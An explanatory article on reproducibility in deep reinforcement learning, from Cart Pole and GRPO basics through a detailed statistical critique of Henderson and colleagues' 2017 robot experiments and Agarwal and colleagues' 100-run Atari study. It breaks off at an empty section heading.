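# Reproducibility in deep reinforcement learning, from the 2017 findings to large language models

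## How a reinforcement learning experiment works and what it means to reproduce one

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that scores the outcome, and adjusts so that behavior that scores well becomes more likely. In deep reinforcement learning, the part that adjusts is a neural network. Researchers first used the method mostly for games and simulated robots. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes it as central to training large language models.

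Deep reinforcement learning results can be hard to reproduce. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) gave the best-known warning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, where they found that scores on simulated robots changed with the random seed, the settings and the codebase. A small example experiment helps show why this can happen.

### Agent, environment, reward

In Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, a program, called the agent, tries to keep a pole balanced on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The cart, the pole and the simulated physics are the environment. At each step, the agent receives the state, here four numbers (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity), and picks one of the two actions. Each step earns a reward of +1. An episode ends when the pole tips more than 12 degrees from vertical, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the center,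 or 500 steps have passed. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, so the maximum return is 500.

The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action. Here it would be a small neural network that takes in the four numbers and outputs two probabilities, say 0.7 for left and 0.3 for right. The agent draws its action from these probabilities. A rollout is a sequence of states and actions produced this way; OpenAI's *Spinning Up Documentation* treats "trajectory" and "episode" as synonyms. Training changes the network's weights until the expected return is high. A run is one complete training, from the starting point to a final score.

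### The policy gradient

Policy-gradient methods change the weights in the direction given by this formula:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

J is the expected return, θ stands for the weights, and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. The gradient of its logarithm points toward weights that make the action more likely. The advantage A measures how much better the action turned out than usual from that state, so an update raises the action's probability when A is positive and lowers it when A is negative. The expectation is over all possible rollouts, but a program can only average over the batch it has collected, so each update uses a noisy estimate of the gradient.

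The older REINFORCE algorithm uses the return from step t onward in place of the advantage. In Cart Pole that return is always positive, so the update pushes up the probability of every action in the batch and pushes harder on the good ones. Subtracting the average return for the state at step t removes this problem and lowers the variance of the gradient estimate. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, show why the subtraction introduces no bias. The probabilities of all actions sum to one, so the gradient of that sum is zero, and any quantity that depends only on the state cancels on average.

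The formula gives the direction of an update but not its size, and too large a step can ruin a working policy. TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization) caps the average divergence between the old and new policies at each update. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) gets a similar effect with less computation by clipping the formula, so that once an action's probability has moved more than a set fraction in the favored direction, further movement no longer increases the value that training maximizes. The clipping range is a hyperparameter, a setting chosen by the researcher rather than learned in training, as are the learning rate and the size of the network.

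### The same update on a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens, so it is already a policy. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the rollout is the finished answer. Wang and colleagues make this substitution, and the policy gradient still applies. The environment is almost trivial, since the next state is just the old text with one token added.

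The reward usually comes once, at the end. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides training after pretraining into instruction fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR suits tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;* (2025) describes the basic version, in which the program gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else.

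PPO normally estimates the usual return with a second network, often about as large as the language model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced an algorithm without it, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, which samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each with the group's average. Take the prompt "What is 17 × 24?" and four sampled answers, two ending in the correct 408 and the others in 398 and 418. One GRPO step then goes like this:

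1. The checker assigns the rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0.
2. Their mean is 0.5. Each reward lies 0.5 from the mean, so their standard deviation is also 0.5.
3. The advantage is the reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. Each right answer gets (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1.
4. Every token of an answer receives that answer's advantage, and a clipped update in the style of PPO changes the weights.

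The credit is crude because every step in an answer gets the same advantage, so a false start in a right answer gets +1 and a sound step in a wrong answer gets −1. The advantages also depend on how many answers in the group are right. With one right answer in four, that answer gets +1.73 and the others get −0.58. When all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no learning signal, a weakness that *RePO* (2025) points out. A model that solves a problem half the time will still produce a uniform group of four one time in eight, so which problems it learns from depends partly on chance.

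Two programs that both use GRPO can differ even in this small calculation. The formula in *DeepSeekMath* gives the divisor only as "std". *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) specifies dividing by the number of answers when computing the standard deviation, which gives the 0.5 above. Many statistics routines divide by one less than that number, which gives advantages of ±0.87. With the 64 answers per question that *DeepSeekMath* used, the discrepancy is under 1 percent. Other variations are larger. Khatri and colleagues describe some recipes that divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch and others that do not divide at all, the latter of which would give ±0.5 here.

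### Where chance enters

A random seed is the number that initializes a program's random number generator and so determines its pseudo-random choices. Chance enters the two kinds of experiment at mostly the same points, with one large exception, shown in the first row.

| Source of chance | Control agent | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | Usually random, different for each seed | Usually one pretrained model, the same in every run |
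| Exploration or sampling | Actions drawn from the policy | Tokens drawn from the model, with several answers per prompt |
| Environment | Random starting states, sometimes random transitions | Little or none when a program checks a single written answer |
| Data order | Order in which collected steps enter the updates | Order of the prompts and their grouping into batches |
| Hardware arithmetic | Rounding that varies with machine and software | The same, plus rounding differences between the software that generates text and the software that trains on it |

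In Cart Pole the environment's share is small but real: each of the four starting numbers is a random draw between −0.05 and 0.05.

A seed can fix everything in the table except the arithmetic. Computers round the results of decimal arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) lists differences between implementations and between hardware among the obstacles to getting the same result twice. These differences can change a language model's output even when sampling is switched off and the model always takes its most probable token. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) reports that vLLM, a common program for generating text, gave different outputs for the same input when the batch size changed. Reinforcement learning is sensitive to such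 differences because the policy produces its own training data. One different token can change the rest of an answer and its reward, which changes the weights that generate the next batch.

Five runs of a control agent with five seeds normally begin from five different random networks, none of which can do the task. Reinforcement learning runs on a language model instead all begin from the same weights, which can already do much of the task. *DeepSeekMath*, for example, started from a model that had already been through pretraining and instruction tuning on mathematics. It seems reasonable to expect less spread among such runs, though this is a guess until someone measures it. That spread would also describe only the reinforcement learning stage on that one starting model, and would leave out the randomness of pretraining, which did begin from random weights.

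Repeating the pretraining as well is rarely feasible. Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar (2024), in *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?*, call full retraining of such models often infeasible. According to Khatri and colleagues, the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours, which was 3.75 percent of the compute used for its pretraining, so the pretraining took roughly 2.7 million GPU-hours. Researchers can instead try a method on several existing pretrained models.

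Chance also affects scores after training has finished. A Cart Pole agent meets new starting positions in every test episode, and a language model samples new answers each time it is asked the same questions. Evaluation variance is the spread of scores from testing one trained model repeatedly. Training-seed variance is the spread of final scores from training the same configuration again with only the seed changed. More testing reduces the uncertainty from evaluation, but measuring training-seed variance requires more training runs.

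### Rerun, reimplementation, replication

"Reproducing" a result can mean several things, and the official terms do little to clarify which. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional body for computer scientists, swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" in 2020. According to ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), "reproduced" now means that another team got the result with the authors' own materials, and "replicated" means that it did so with materials it developed independently. ACM therefore counts writing new code from a paper's description as replication. Desai and colleagues call it independent reproducibility, and Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, classify it as robustness.

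Three plainer words avoid most of the trouble, with "reproducibility" left as the name for the whole subject.

A rerun runs the original code on the original data. If the seed is the same, it tests whether the authors supplied everything needed and whether the machine behaves the same way. A rerun with a new seed gives another sample of how much results vary between training seeds. Neither can expose a mistake in the code, because both use the same code.

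A reimplementation is new code written from the paper. It tests whether the description is complete and whether the result comes from the method as described or from something in the authors' program. Pineau and colleagues see significant value in reimplementation because research code often contains errors. It is also much harder than using the original code. They cite an attempt by Raff to reproduce 255 machine learning papers, which succeeded for 63.5 percent of them. Desai and colleagues say this was done without the original code. The success rate was 85 percent when the original authors helped and 4 percent when they did not reply, although authors who trusted their results may have been more willing to help.

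A replication tests whether the conclusion still holds after a deliberate change of conditions, such as a different task, dataset or pretrained model. *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024) quotes a similar definition from the US National Academies: consistent results across studies that address the same question, each with its own data.

Desai and colleagues rank these efforts by rigor and advise generally favoring the more rigorous kind when results conflict. This works well when the more rigorous effort succeeds, but a failure is harder to interpret. If a method helps one pretrained model and not another, the original finding may be false, or it may be true only of the first model. Rerunning the original experiment would help to tell which.

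Two runs with different seeds shouldn't be expected to produce identical scores, so researchers need another way to decide what counts as the same result. Under Gundersen's definitions, which *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) adopts, an experiment can count as reproducible even when the outcomes differ, as long as the same analysis leads to the same interpretation. For a comparison of two training methods, this means checking whether the gap between their scores is large compared with the variation between runs.

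### Standard deviation and standard error

Suppose five Cart Pole runs, identical except for the seed, end with average returns of 420, 500, 380, 460 and 440. The mean is 440. The differences from the mean are −20, 60, −60, 20 and 0, and their squares add up to 8,000. Dividing by four (one less than the number of runs, because the mean comes from the same five scores) gives 2,000. The square root of that, about 45, is the standard deviation, which describes how far a single run typically lands from the mean.

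The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, which here is 45 / √5, or about 20. It estimates how far the mean of the five runs is likely to be from the true mean. With twenty runs it would fall to about 10, but the standard deviation would stay near 45, because adding runs does not reduce the variation between them.

Both "440 ± 45" (the standard deviation) and "440 ± 20" (the standard error) are therefore correct summaries of the same experiment, and readers can't tell which measure a paper is using unless it says so. Henderson and colleagues print the standard error over five runs, so the standard deviation across their runs is about 2.2 times the printed figure. A 95 percent confidence interval is wider than the range given by the standard error. For five runs with roughly bell-shaped scores, it extends about 2.8 standard errors on each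 side of the mean, or from 384 to 496 in this example.

Suppose these five runs are the baseline, the existing method that a new one is compared with. Five runs of the new method average 470, also with a standard error of 20. The improvement is 30 points, but the standard error of the difference is √(20² + 20²), or about 28. Two equally good methods would show a gap at least this large about one time in three.

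A single training run can't provide a standard deviation across runs. A language-model paper may still report a "±" next to its pass@1, the share of problems a model solves with one sampled answer, after averaging over many samples from one trained model. This "±" measures only evaluation variance, and it can be very small even when a second training run would have scored several points higher or lower.

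## Henderson and colleagues' experiments on simulated robots

Henderson and colleagues' warning grew out of a smaller paper from the same year. In *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017) trained two algorithms on two simulated robots and found that scores varied widely with the settings and sometimes with the seed alone. Riashat Islam and Peter Henderson contributed equally to both papers. The larger paper covers four algorithms and more tasks, and adds a comparison of codebases, significance tests and a survey of earlier papers.

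### The design

The tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. HalfCheetah is a flat, two-legged body with six motors that earns reward for running forward. Hopper is a single leg with three motors, and its episode ends when it falls. Walker2d has two legs, and its episode also ends when it falls. Swimmer is a chain of links in a simulated liquid. In each task, an action is a list of numbers, one per motor.

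The four algorithms are TRPO, PPO, ACKTR (Actor Critic using Kronecker-Factored Trust Region) and DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient). Like TRPO and PPO, ACKTR limits how far each update moves the policy, but it computes the update differently. Unlike the other three, DDPG uses a policy that outputs one action instead of probabilities. A second network estimates the return from each action, and training moves the policy toward actions with higher estimates. DDPG explores by adding noise to its actions.

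For most experiments, Henderson and colleagues used the implementations in OpenAI Baselines, a public code collection. They started from the default settings, changed one factor at a time, and trained five runs of two million steps for each setting, using the same five seeds. A run's score is its average return over the last 100 episodes. Figures after "±" are standard errors. When two settings with five runs each are compared, a difference between their mean scores is significant at the usual 5 percent level if it is at least about 2.3 times its standard error.

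### Network size and activation function

The default policy network has two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of 64 units each. Henderson's team also tried two larger networks that were common in earlier papers.

| Algorithm and task | 64, 64 | 100, 50, 25 | 400, 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Hopper | 2790 ± 62 | 2592 ± 196 | 61 ± 33 |
| PPO, HalfCheetah | 2201 ± 323 | 1314 ± 340 | −1180 ± 444 |
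| TRPO, Hopper | 2828 ± 70 | 2812 ± 88 | 2909 ± 87 |
| DDPG, HalfCheetah | 4198 ± 606 | 5600 ± 601 | 5579 ± 354 |
| ACKTR, Hopper | 1608 ± 66 | 2287 ± 946 | 2577 ± 529 |

PPO learns to hop with the small network but learns almost nothing with the largest one. The gap in performance is about 39 times its standard error, so variation between random seeds can't explain it. The same change barely affects TRPO and may even help DDPG.

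A footnote in the paper gives a likely reason. Each update changed the policy about 34 times as much with the 400, 300 network as with the 64, 64 network, measured by the divergence between the old and new policies. A lower learning rate or a tighter clipping range might have fixed PPO's performance, but the experiment changed one factor at a time, so it couldn't show whether they would. It does reflect the situation of someone who copies a published algorithm and most of its settings but has to guess the network size.

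The size of the value network, which estimates returns, also matters, but its effects follow a different pattern. Giving PPO's value network 400 and 300 units did not visibly hurt its Hopper score (2704 ± 37). The same change to ACKTR's value network cut its Hopper score from 1930 ± 185 to 152 ± 47, although ACKTR had performed well with a large policy network.

Results also depended on the activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input. The tanh function squeezes values into the range from −1 to 1, while ReLU keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Switching the policy network from tanh to ReLU raised TRPO's score on HalfCheetah from 205 ± 256 to 1045 ± 114. The same switch in PPO's value network lowered PPO's score on HalfCheetah from 2201 ± 323 to 1288 ± 12. ReLU and a close variant usually did best in the policy network, but Henderson and colleagues found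 no rule that held across algorithms and tasks.

The two papers disagree on whether network size matters for TRPO on HalfCheetah. Islam and colleagues found the 400, 300 network clearly best. In the later paper, the same codebase, rllab, scored 738 ± 240 with that network and 834 ± 317 with the small one, so neither was clearly better. The earlier runs lasted much longer and used ReLU rather than tanh, so both results may be right under their own conditions.

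### Reward scale and batch size

Several earlier papers multiplied every reward by a constant, often 0.1, before training DDPG. This scales every policy's return equally, so the best policy stays the best, but it also changes the size of the numbers that the second network predicts, and with them the size of its gradients.

Islam and colleagues got much higher returns on HalfCheetah when they left rewards unscaled than when they multiplied them by 0.1, the factor earlier authors had recommended. Henderson and colleagues found that DDPG failed to learn on HalfCheetah with factors below 0.01, while factors of 1 and 10 often worked well. Layer normalization, which rescales the values inside each layer of the network, changed how much the factor mattered. Henderson and colleagues concluded that anyone who uses DDPG as a baseline should tune its reward scale.

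Islam's and Henderson's teams reached opposite conclusions about batch size, the number of steps that TRPO collects before each update. Islam's team tried 1,000, 5,000 and 25,000 and found the largest best. Henderson's found 1,024 best, with scores falling as the batch grew. The stopping rule probably explains the difference. Islam's team fixed the number of updates, so a larger batch also meant more data. When the total number of steps is fixed instead, a larger batch means fewer updates. A reader who followed the first paper and used large batches with a fixed total number of steps would have got worse results.

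### Three programs for one algorithm

Many researchers write their own version of a baseline algorithm or take one from a public collection. To test whether the choice of implementation affects results, Henderson and colleagues compared the original TRPO code with the rllab and OpenAI Baselines versions, using a policy network with two hidden layers of 64 units in each.

| TRPO code | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
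|---|---|---|
| Original | 1939 ± 140 | 2674 ± 227 |
| rllab | 834 ± 317 | 1303 ± 89 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 205 ± 256 | 2828 ± 70 |

On HalfCheetah, the original code outscores Baselines by about six times the standard error of the difference. Scores for rllab and Baselines differ by only about 1.5 times the standard error, so their order is uncertain. Baselines has the lowest score on HalfCheetah but the highest on Hopper, so no program is best on both tasks.

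The main text describes the hyperparameters as the same, but the supplement lists exceptions. The original code and rllab used batches of 20,000 steps in the codebase comparison, against a default of 5,000 for Baselines. Rllab also estimated returns with a linear function, because its TensorFlow version offered nothing else, while the default was a neural network. Part of the gap is therefore a difference in settings. (Why code that implements the same formulas should behave so differently is a question that later work on PPO and TRPO took up.)

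The comparison for DDPG looks better controlled, since the supplement describes all hyperparameters as constant. On HalfCheetah, Baselines scored 4198 ± 606, rllab++ (a modified version of rllab) 2771 ± 535 and rllab 1573 ± 385. The highest and lowest scores differ by more than 3.5 standard errors, but neither difference between adjacent scores is conclusive.

The figure of 205 is also hard to reconcile with other results in the paper. Elsewhere, the Baselines version of TRPO averages 1,255 on HalfCheetah, with settings that Henderson and colleagues again call the default. They don't explain the 1,255. A supplementary table lists 1,046, which matches the ReLU score and may come from that network. If 1,255 is the better estimate, the original code's lead shrinks from more than ninefold to about 1.5-fold, which would still be a real difference.

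### Four tasks and a reversed ranking

The next experiment kept the default settings and compared all four algorithms on four tasks. The table shows the mean final returns.

| Task | DDPG | ACKTR | PPO | TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5037 | 3888 | 3043 | 1255 |
| Hopper | 1632 | 2546 | 2715 | 2965 |
| Walker2d | 1582 | 2285 | 2926 | 3072 |
| Swimmer | 31 | 50 | 107 | 214 |

The algorithms' order on HalfCheetah is exactly reversed on each of the other three tasks. Several neighboring scores are too close to separate with five runs, but DDPG's drop from first to last is hard to dismiss. An author with a new method related to DDPG could make it look very good by reporting only HalfCheetah.

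Henderson and colleagues attribute the reversal to stability. HalfCheetah is fairly stable, so DDPG can add noise to its actions and still collect useful experience. On Hopper, the noise can tip the robot over and end the episode, which makes it hard to learn how good each action is. DDPG then tends to learn only to stay upright until the 1,000-step limit, since Hopper gives a small bonus for each step survived.

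In Swimmer, a policy can earn a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing in the liquid without really swimming. A learning curve that rises to 130 looks like successful training, and only a video of the robot reveals the problem. PPO's average return of 107 is below that level, so it is not evidence of swimming. TRPO's average of 214 is above it, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 141 to 287, and an average over five runs could combine policies that swim with policies that flail. More seeds would not have helped here, because the score measures the wrong thing. Henderson's team recommended showing the learned behavior alongside the returns.

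### Ten identical runs in two groups

In the paper's most often quoted result, Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two average learning curves separated clearly. A t-test, which compares the gap between two means with its standard error, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large when there is no true difference. There could be none here, because both groups ran the same algorithm with the same settings.

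Some later descriptions of this experiment are inaccurate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a seed experiment with five algorithms, including TD3 and SAC, on six tasks. Henderson and colleagues used neither TD3 nor SAC, and they split runs into groups only for TRPO and DDPG, on two tasks.

The result first appeared in the workshop paper, with t and p identical to four decimal places, so both papers almost certainly report the same ten runs. But Islam and colleagues write that they used their best tuned configuration, while the supplement to the later paper lists the default one. The workshop paper also reports the same test on Hopper, where the difference was not significant (t = 2.22, p = 0.18). The later paper includes only the HalfCheetah figures.

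The published p-value depends on how the ten runs were divided into two groups of five, which can be done in 126 ways. Suppose the final scores were the whole numbers from 1 to 10. Putting the top five in one group and the bottom five in the other gives means of 8 and 3, t = 5 and p of about 0.001. That is smaller than the published p-value, even though the scores are ordinary. Anyone free to choose the split can nearly always find a "significant" one, while a random draw would produce this split one time in 126.

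Both papers describe the grouping as random, but neither reports whether the authors tried one split or several. Islam and colleagues said they wanted to find out whether significantly different curves were possible. Searching through splits would be legitimate for that purpose, but it would make the p-value meaningless as a measure of how often the problem occurs.

**What the test compared.** The two published numbers don't fit together as one ordinary test. With five runs in each group, a t of 9.09 should come with a p-value below 0.001. The code that Islam and colleagues released suggests why. One script averages the learning curves of several runs and saves the result as a single file. A separate comparison script takes exactly two files and works in three steps:

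1. At each training iteration, it reads the average return from each file and computes a t-test between the two.
2. For the spread and the sample size in that test, it uses the recorded variation between episodes and the number of episodes.
3. It averages all the t-values and, separately, all the p-values along the curve.

If the authors averaged each group with the first script and compared the two resulting files with the second, the test ignored the variation between runs. A footnote in the workshop paper supports this reading, since it describes another comparison as a t-test "on the sample rollouts". The test would then show only whether two sets of trained policies differ in their episode scores. With enough episodes, it would find a difference between almost any two runs, because no two seeds produce quite the same policy. It would have measured the gap against evaluation variance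 when it should have used training-seed variance.

Averaging along the curve is a lesser problem. Successive points come from the same runs, so thousands of them add little independent evidence. But doubling an average of valid p-values gives a valid, if cautious, p-value, which here would be 0.0032 and still small. However, the average doesn't show whether the groups differ in learning speed or in final performance. Two groups can be far apart for most of training because one learned faster, and still finish close together.

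Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, began with two groups of five DDPG runs on HalfCheetah whose scores differed with p = 0.031, even though the code and settings were identical. They then repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 runs of one DDPG configuration and recorded how often statistical tests wrongly reported a difference. With five runs per group, Welch's t-test, which allows unequal spreads, did so slightly more than 5 percent of the time, close to the intended rate. A bootstrap test, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the scores, did so about 10 percent of the time.

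The p-value of 0.0016 is not usable evidence, but the gap between the curves is real. The tables in the workshop paper imply about 25 episodes per iteration and a standard deviation of roughly 450 between episodes. With these values, the t-test formula suggests that the two averages were about 1,100 points apart, when typical returns were between 3,600 and 5,000. Regardless of how the ten runs were split into groups, a gap that large requires a standard deviation of at least 600 points across them. By this rough estimate, an improvement of several hundred points over a baseline, measured on a handful of such runs, could easily be luck.

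Larger samples support the same conclusion. Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023), in *AdaStop*, trained PPO, SAC, DDPG and TRPO 30 times each on Hopper and found that the scores usually clustered around several values instead of forming a single bell curve. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) reports 40 seeds per task for a different agent. On a walking task, most of the variance came from a few runs that failed to learn early on and never recovered. When scores are distributed this way, a group's average depends heavily on how many failed runs it happens to include.

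### What earlier papers had reported

The supplement to the 2017 paper surveys how earlier authors ran and reported the same baselines. The survey covers few papers, but they include the ones that introduced the algorithms.

The settings varied a good deal. Among four papers that used TRPO as a baseline, two used batches of 5,000 steps, one used 10,000 and one used 25,000. Three had a policy network with hidden layers of 100, 50 and 25 units, and one had two hidden layers of 64 units. For DDPG, three papers each used a different policy network. Two multiplied rewards by 0.1, and the entry for the third is blank. Henderson and colleagues add that authors often did not report the range of values they had tried, so readers couldn't tell how much effort they had put into tuning the baseline.

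All seven papers listed used few runs. Three used five, one used three, and one used between three and nine. The other two averaged only their best runs, the best five in one and the best two or three in the paper that introduced ACKTR. Averaging only the best runs raises the score without improving the method. In the Cart Pole example, the five runs average 440 and the best two average 480. Islam and colleagues also point out that known codebases contained programs that search for the best seed as if it were a hyperparameter.

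Measures of uncertainty were rarer still. The supplement tabulates results from six papers, and only those from a 2016 benchmark by the makers of rllab have standard errors. Many of the average returns are marked as approximate, presumably because someone had to read them off a graph. Others are given only as the highest average reached during training. This makes unstable algorithms look better than they are, since a policy that peaks and then collapses keeps its peak score.

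These habits left readers with no agreed score for a baseline. Published maximum returns for TRPO on HalfCheetah were 2,889, 4,734 and 4,855, so a new method that reached 4,000 would beat only one of those scores. Average returns after 500 iterations also differed. They were 1,914 in the rllab benchmark and 3,576 in experiments by Islam's team, who used the same codebase with their own tuned settings.

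The survey mistakenly lists 5,197 as the maximum for the team's TRPO runs after 500 iterations. According to the workshop paper, the maximum was 3,981 after 500 iterations and 5,197 after 5,000.

### Significance tests on five runs

Few reinforcement learning papers at the time tested whether their improvements were larger than chance would produce. Henderson and colleagues tried three ways of testing this on the final scores from their four-task comparison, this time treating each run as one data point. In their main example, ACKTR's average score on Walker2d is 44 percent higher than DDPG's (2,285 against 1,582).

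- The t-test gives t = 1.03 and p = 0.334.
- The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test looks for the score at which the shares of runs below it differ most between the two groups. The largest difference is 0.40, or two runs out of five, with p = 0.697.
- The bootstrap draws five scores at random from each group, allowing repeats, and recomputes the percentage difference, 10,000 times over. The 95 percent interval runs from −81 to +112 percent.

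All three lead to the conclusion that five runs can't establish which algorithm is better here, even though many papers would have presented the gap as a clear win.

The choice of statistical tests has drawn criticism. Colas and colleagues advise against using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare algorithms, because it detects any difference between two sets of scores, including a difference in spread alone, and can't establish which algorithm is better. They also warn against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs. With five scores, the bootstrap produces an interval that extends roughly 1.75 standard errors on each side of the mean, but a correct interval for normally distributed scores extends about 2.8. The confidence intervals in the 2017 paper are therefore too narrow, and the greater uncertainty strengthens the paper's point about Walker2d.

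For HalfCheetah, the significance table in the supplement does not match the table of means. Its percentage differences imply averages of 6,297 for DDPG and 1,568 for TRPO, but the table of means gives 5,037 and 1,255. Both implied values are 25 percent too high. Henderson and colleagues scaled scores up by 25 percent for a separate analysis described below, so scaled data probably got into the significance calculation by mistake. This affects at least one comparison. The table reports a significant difference between DDPG and PPO (t = 2.67, p = 0.029), but the published means and intervals give a t of about 1.9 and a p of about 0.09, which is not significant.

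The 25 percent increase comes from a power analysis, which checks whether a sample is large enough. Henderson and colleagues multiplied some scores by 1.25, simulated many comparisons with the unscaled scores, and counted how often the artificial improvement was statistically significant. It was significant in every simulation for TRPO and PPO on Hopper, and in none for DDPG on HalfCheetah. For ACKTR on HalfCheetah, 12 percent of the simulations showed a significant improvement and 9 percent showed a significant change in the wrong direction. Five runs may therefore be plenty for one algorithm on one task and nearly useless for another, so Henderson and colleagues declined to recommend a fixed number. Later researchers used much larger samples to study how many runs are enough.

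### The recommendations

Most of the advice in the 2017 paper follows directly from the experiments. Authors should tune a baseline until it at least matches its originally published score, and should check a new implementation of it against the original code. They should run many seeds, average over all of them, and test whether the difference is significant. They should cover a range of tasks and show what the trained policy does. Henderson and colleagues considered it most important for reproducibility that authors report every hyperparameter, the implementation details, the experimental setup and the evaluation method, for the baselines as well as the new method.

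That priority fits their evidence. The largest effects in the paper, such as PPO's collapse with a big network, come from choices that an author could disclose in a line of text. Disclosure helps much less with seeds, because a reader who knows that a score comes from three runs still has only three runs to judge by. Reducing that uncertainty takes more runs, and therefore more computing time.

They also hoped for algorithms that adjust their own hyperparameters, which would leave much less room for unfair tuning. Because no algorithm performed best on every task, they suggested that researchers state the setting in which a new method would be useful.

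Researchers were slow to follow the advice on seeds. Islam and colleagues had already asked for more than five runs per result, but Henderson and colleagues used five for most of their experiments. Mathieu and colleagues counted the runs in deep reinforcement learning papers at the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning, a leading venue. Of the 18 papers that used MuJoCo tasks, 11 had between three and five runs, and only three had more than ten.

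## One hundred runs per algorithm on Atari and control tasks

A paper with three or five runs can't show how much its average result would change if someone repeated the training. Measuring this requires training the same algorithm many more times and checking how much the average varies across small samples of those runs. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) did this for Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) did it for simulated robots in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and came to a different view of what authors should report.

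### Five algorithms on 26 games

In an Atari task, the agent sees the screen of an old console game and chooses joystick moves. The Atari 100k benchmark allows 100,000 training steps, or two to three hours of play, on each of 26 games. Points mean different things in different games, so researchers rescale the scores so that random play scores 0 and an average human scores 1. They usually average the runs on each game and report the median of the 26 averages. Most papers used three or five runs per game, and a few used 10 or 20.

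Agarwal and colleagues chose five algorithms from recent papers: DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR. All five build on Rainbow, which learns to estimate the return from each possible action. The team trained each algorithm 100 times on every game and scored each trained agent over 100 episodes. To imitate a paper with five runs, they drew five of the 100 runs at random, allowing repeats, and computed the median across games. They did this 100,000 times for each sample size to show how much a published median could vary by chance. Including extra runs for checking, the study used 18,200 training runs and 2,400 to 3,600 days of GPU time.

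The medians varied widely from draw to draw, and several published figures lay far above or below the average draw. For example, OTR has higher published scores than DER, but the hundred runs suggest that DER may be better. A stable median on this benchmark required closer to 50 or 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that experienced researchers often regard as enough.

The team also compared SPR with a hypothetical algorithm whose scores were SPR's raised by a fixed percentage. Comparing medians, they needed 25 runs to establish a 25 percent improvement and 100 runs to establish a 10 percent improvement. But even when there was no improvement, two sets of 100 runs could differ by as much as 20 percent, so 100 runs looks like too few to establish a 10 percent improvement.

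Fixing the seeds would not have helped. The team trained DER twice on the same 100 seeds and found only a small correlation between the two sets of scores, because GPU arithmetic varied between runs. Even if a seed gave the same score every time, that score would not show how the algorithm performs on other seeds.

### Why the median needs so many runs

With 26 games, the median is the average of the 13th and 14th highest scores. The other 24 scores affect it only by being above or below these two, so most of the information from a compute-intensive experiment goes unused.

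The median is also biased, meaning that its average over many small experiments differs from the value that unlimited runs would give. Suppose an algorithm plays three games. It always scores 0.2 on the first and 1.0 on the second, and it scores 0 or 0.8 with equal probability on the third. Its true average on the third game is 0.4, which is also the true median across the three games. With a single run per game, the median is 0.2 if the third score is 0, and 0.8 if the third score is 0.8. The expected median is therefore 0.5, higher than the true median of 0.4. More runs bring the third game's average closer to 0.4 and shrink the bias.

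Bias in the median score matters when papers use different numbers of runs. Agarwal and colleagues found that SPR's expected median with five runs differed by 0.03 from its median with 100, while its average improvement over one version of DrQ was only 0.08. The size and direction of the bias depended on the algorithm, so no single correction would fix an existing table of results.

### CURL's lead over DER

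The published scores on which CURL appeared to beat DER measured different things. The usual score is an agent's performance at the end of training, but CURL reported the highest result from ten evaluations during training.

Reporting the maximum of several evaluations favors lucky ones. If ten independent evaluations were normally distributed around the true score, the highest would average about 1.5 standard deviations above it. When Agarwal and colleagues also scored DER by its maximum, its result rose far above the one published for CURL. Their runs strongly favored DER under the usual scoring rule as well.

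The evidence that the scoring rule inflates results is very good because it compares DER with itself. The ranking is a little less certain. DER had no public code, so the team wrote its own version, and used 10 steps of actual reward in each return estimate instead of 20 to match DrQ and SPR. Some of DER's strength may come from that change.

The scores reported for a method called SUNRISE benefited from a different maximum, taken over hyperparameter configurations. Each game's score came from the best of eight configurations, each run three times. Agarwal's team imitated this selection for DER by varying a dummy hyperparameter that had no effect. Choosing the best of these eight identical configurations reproduced much of SUNRISE's published improvement over DER.

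### The interquartile mean and the stratified bootstrap

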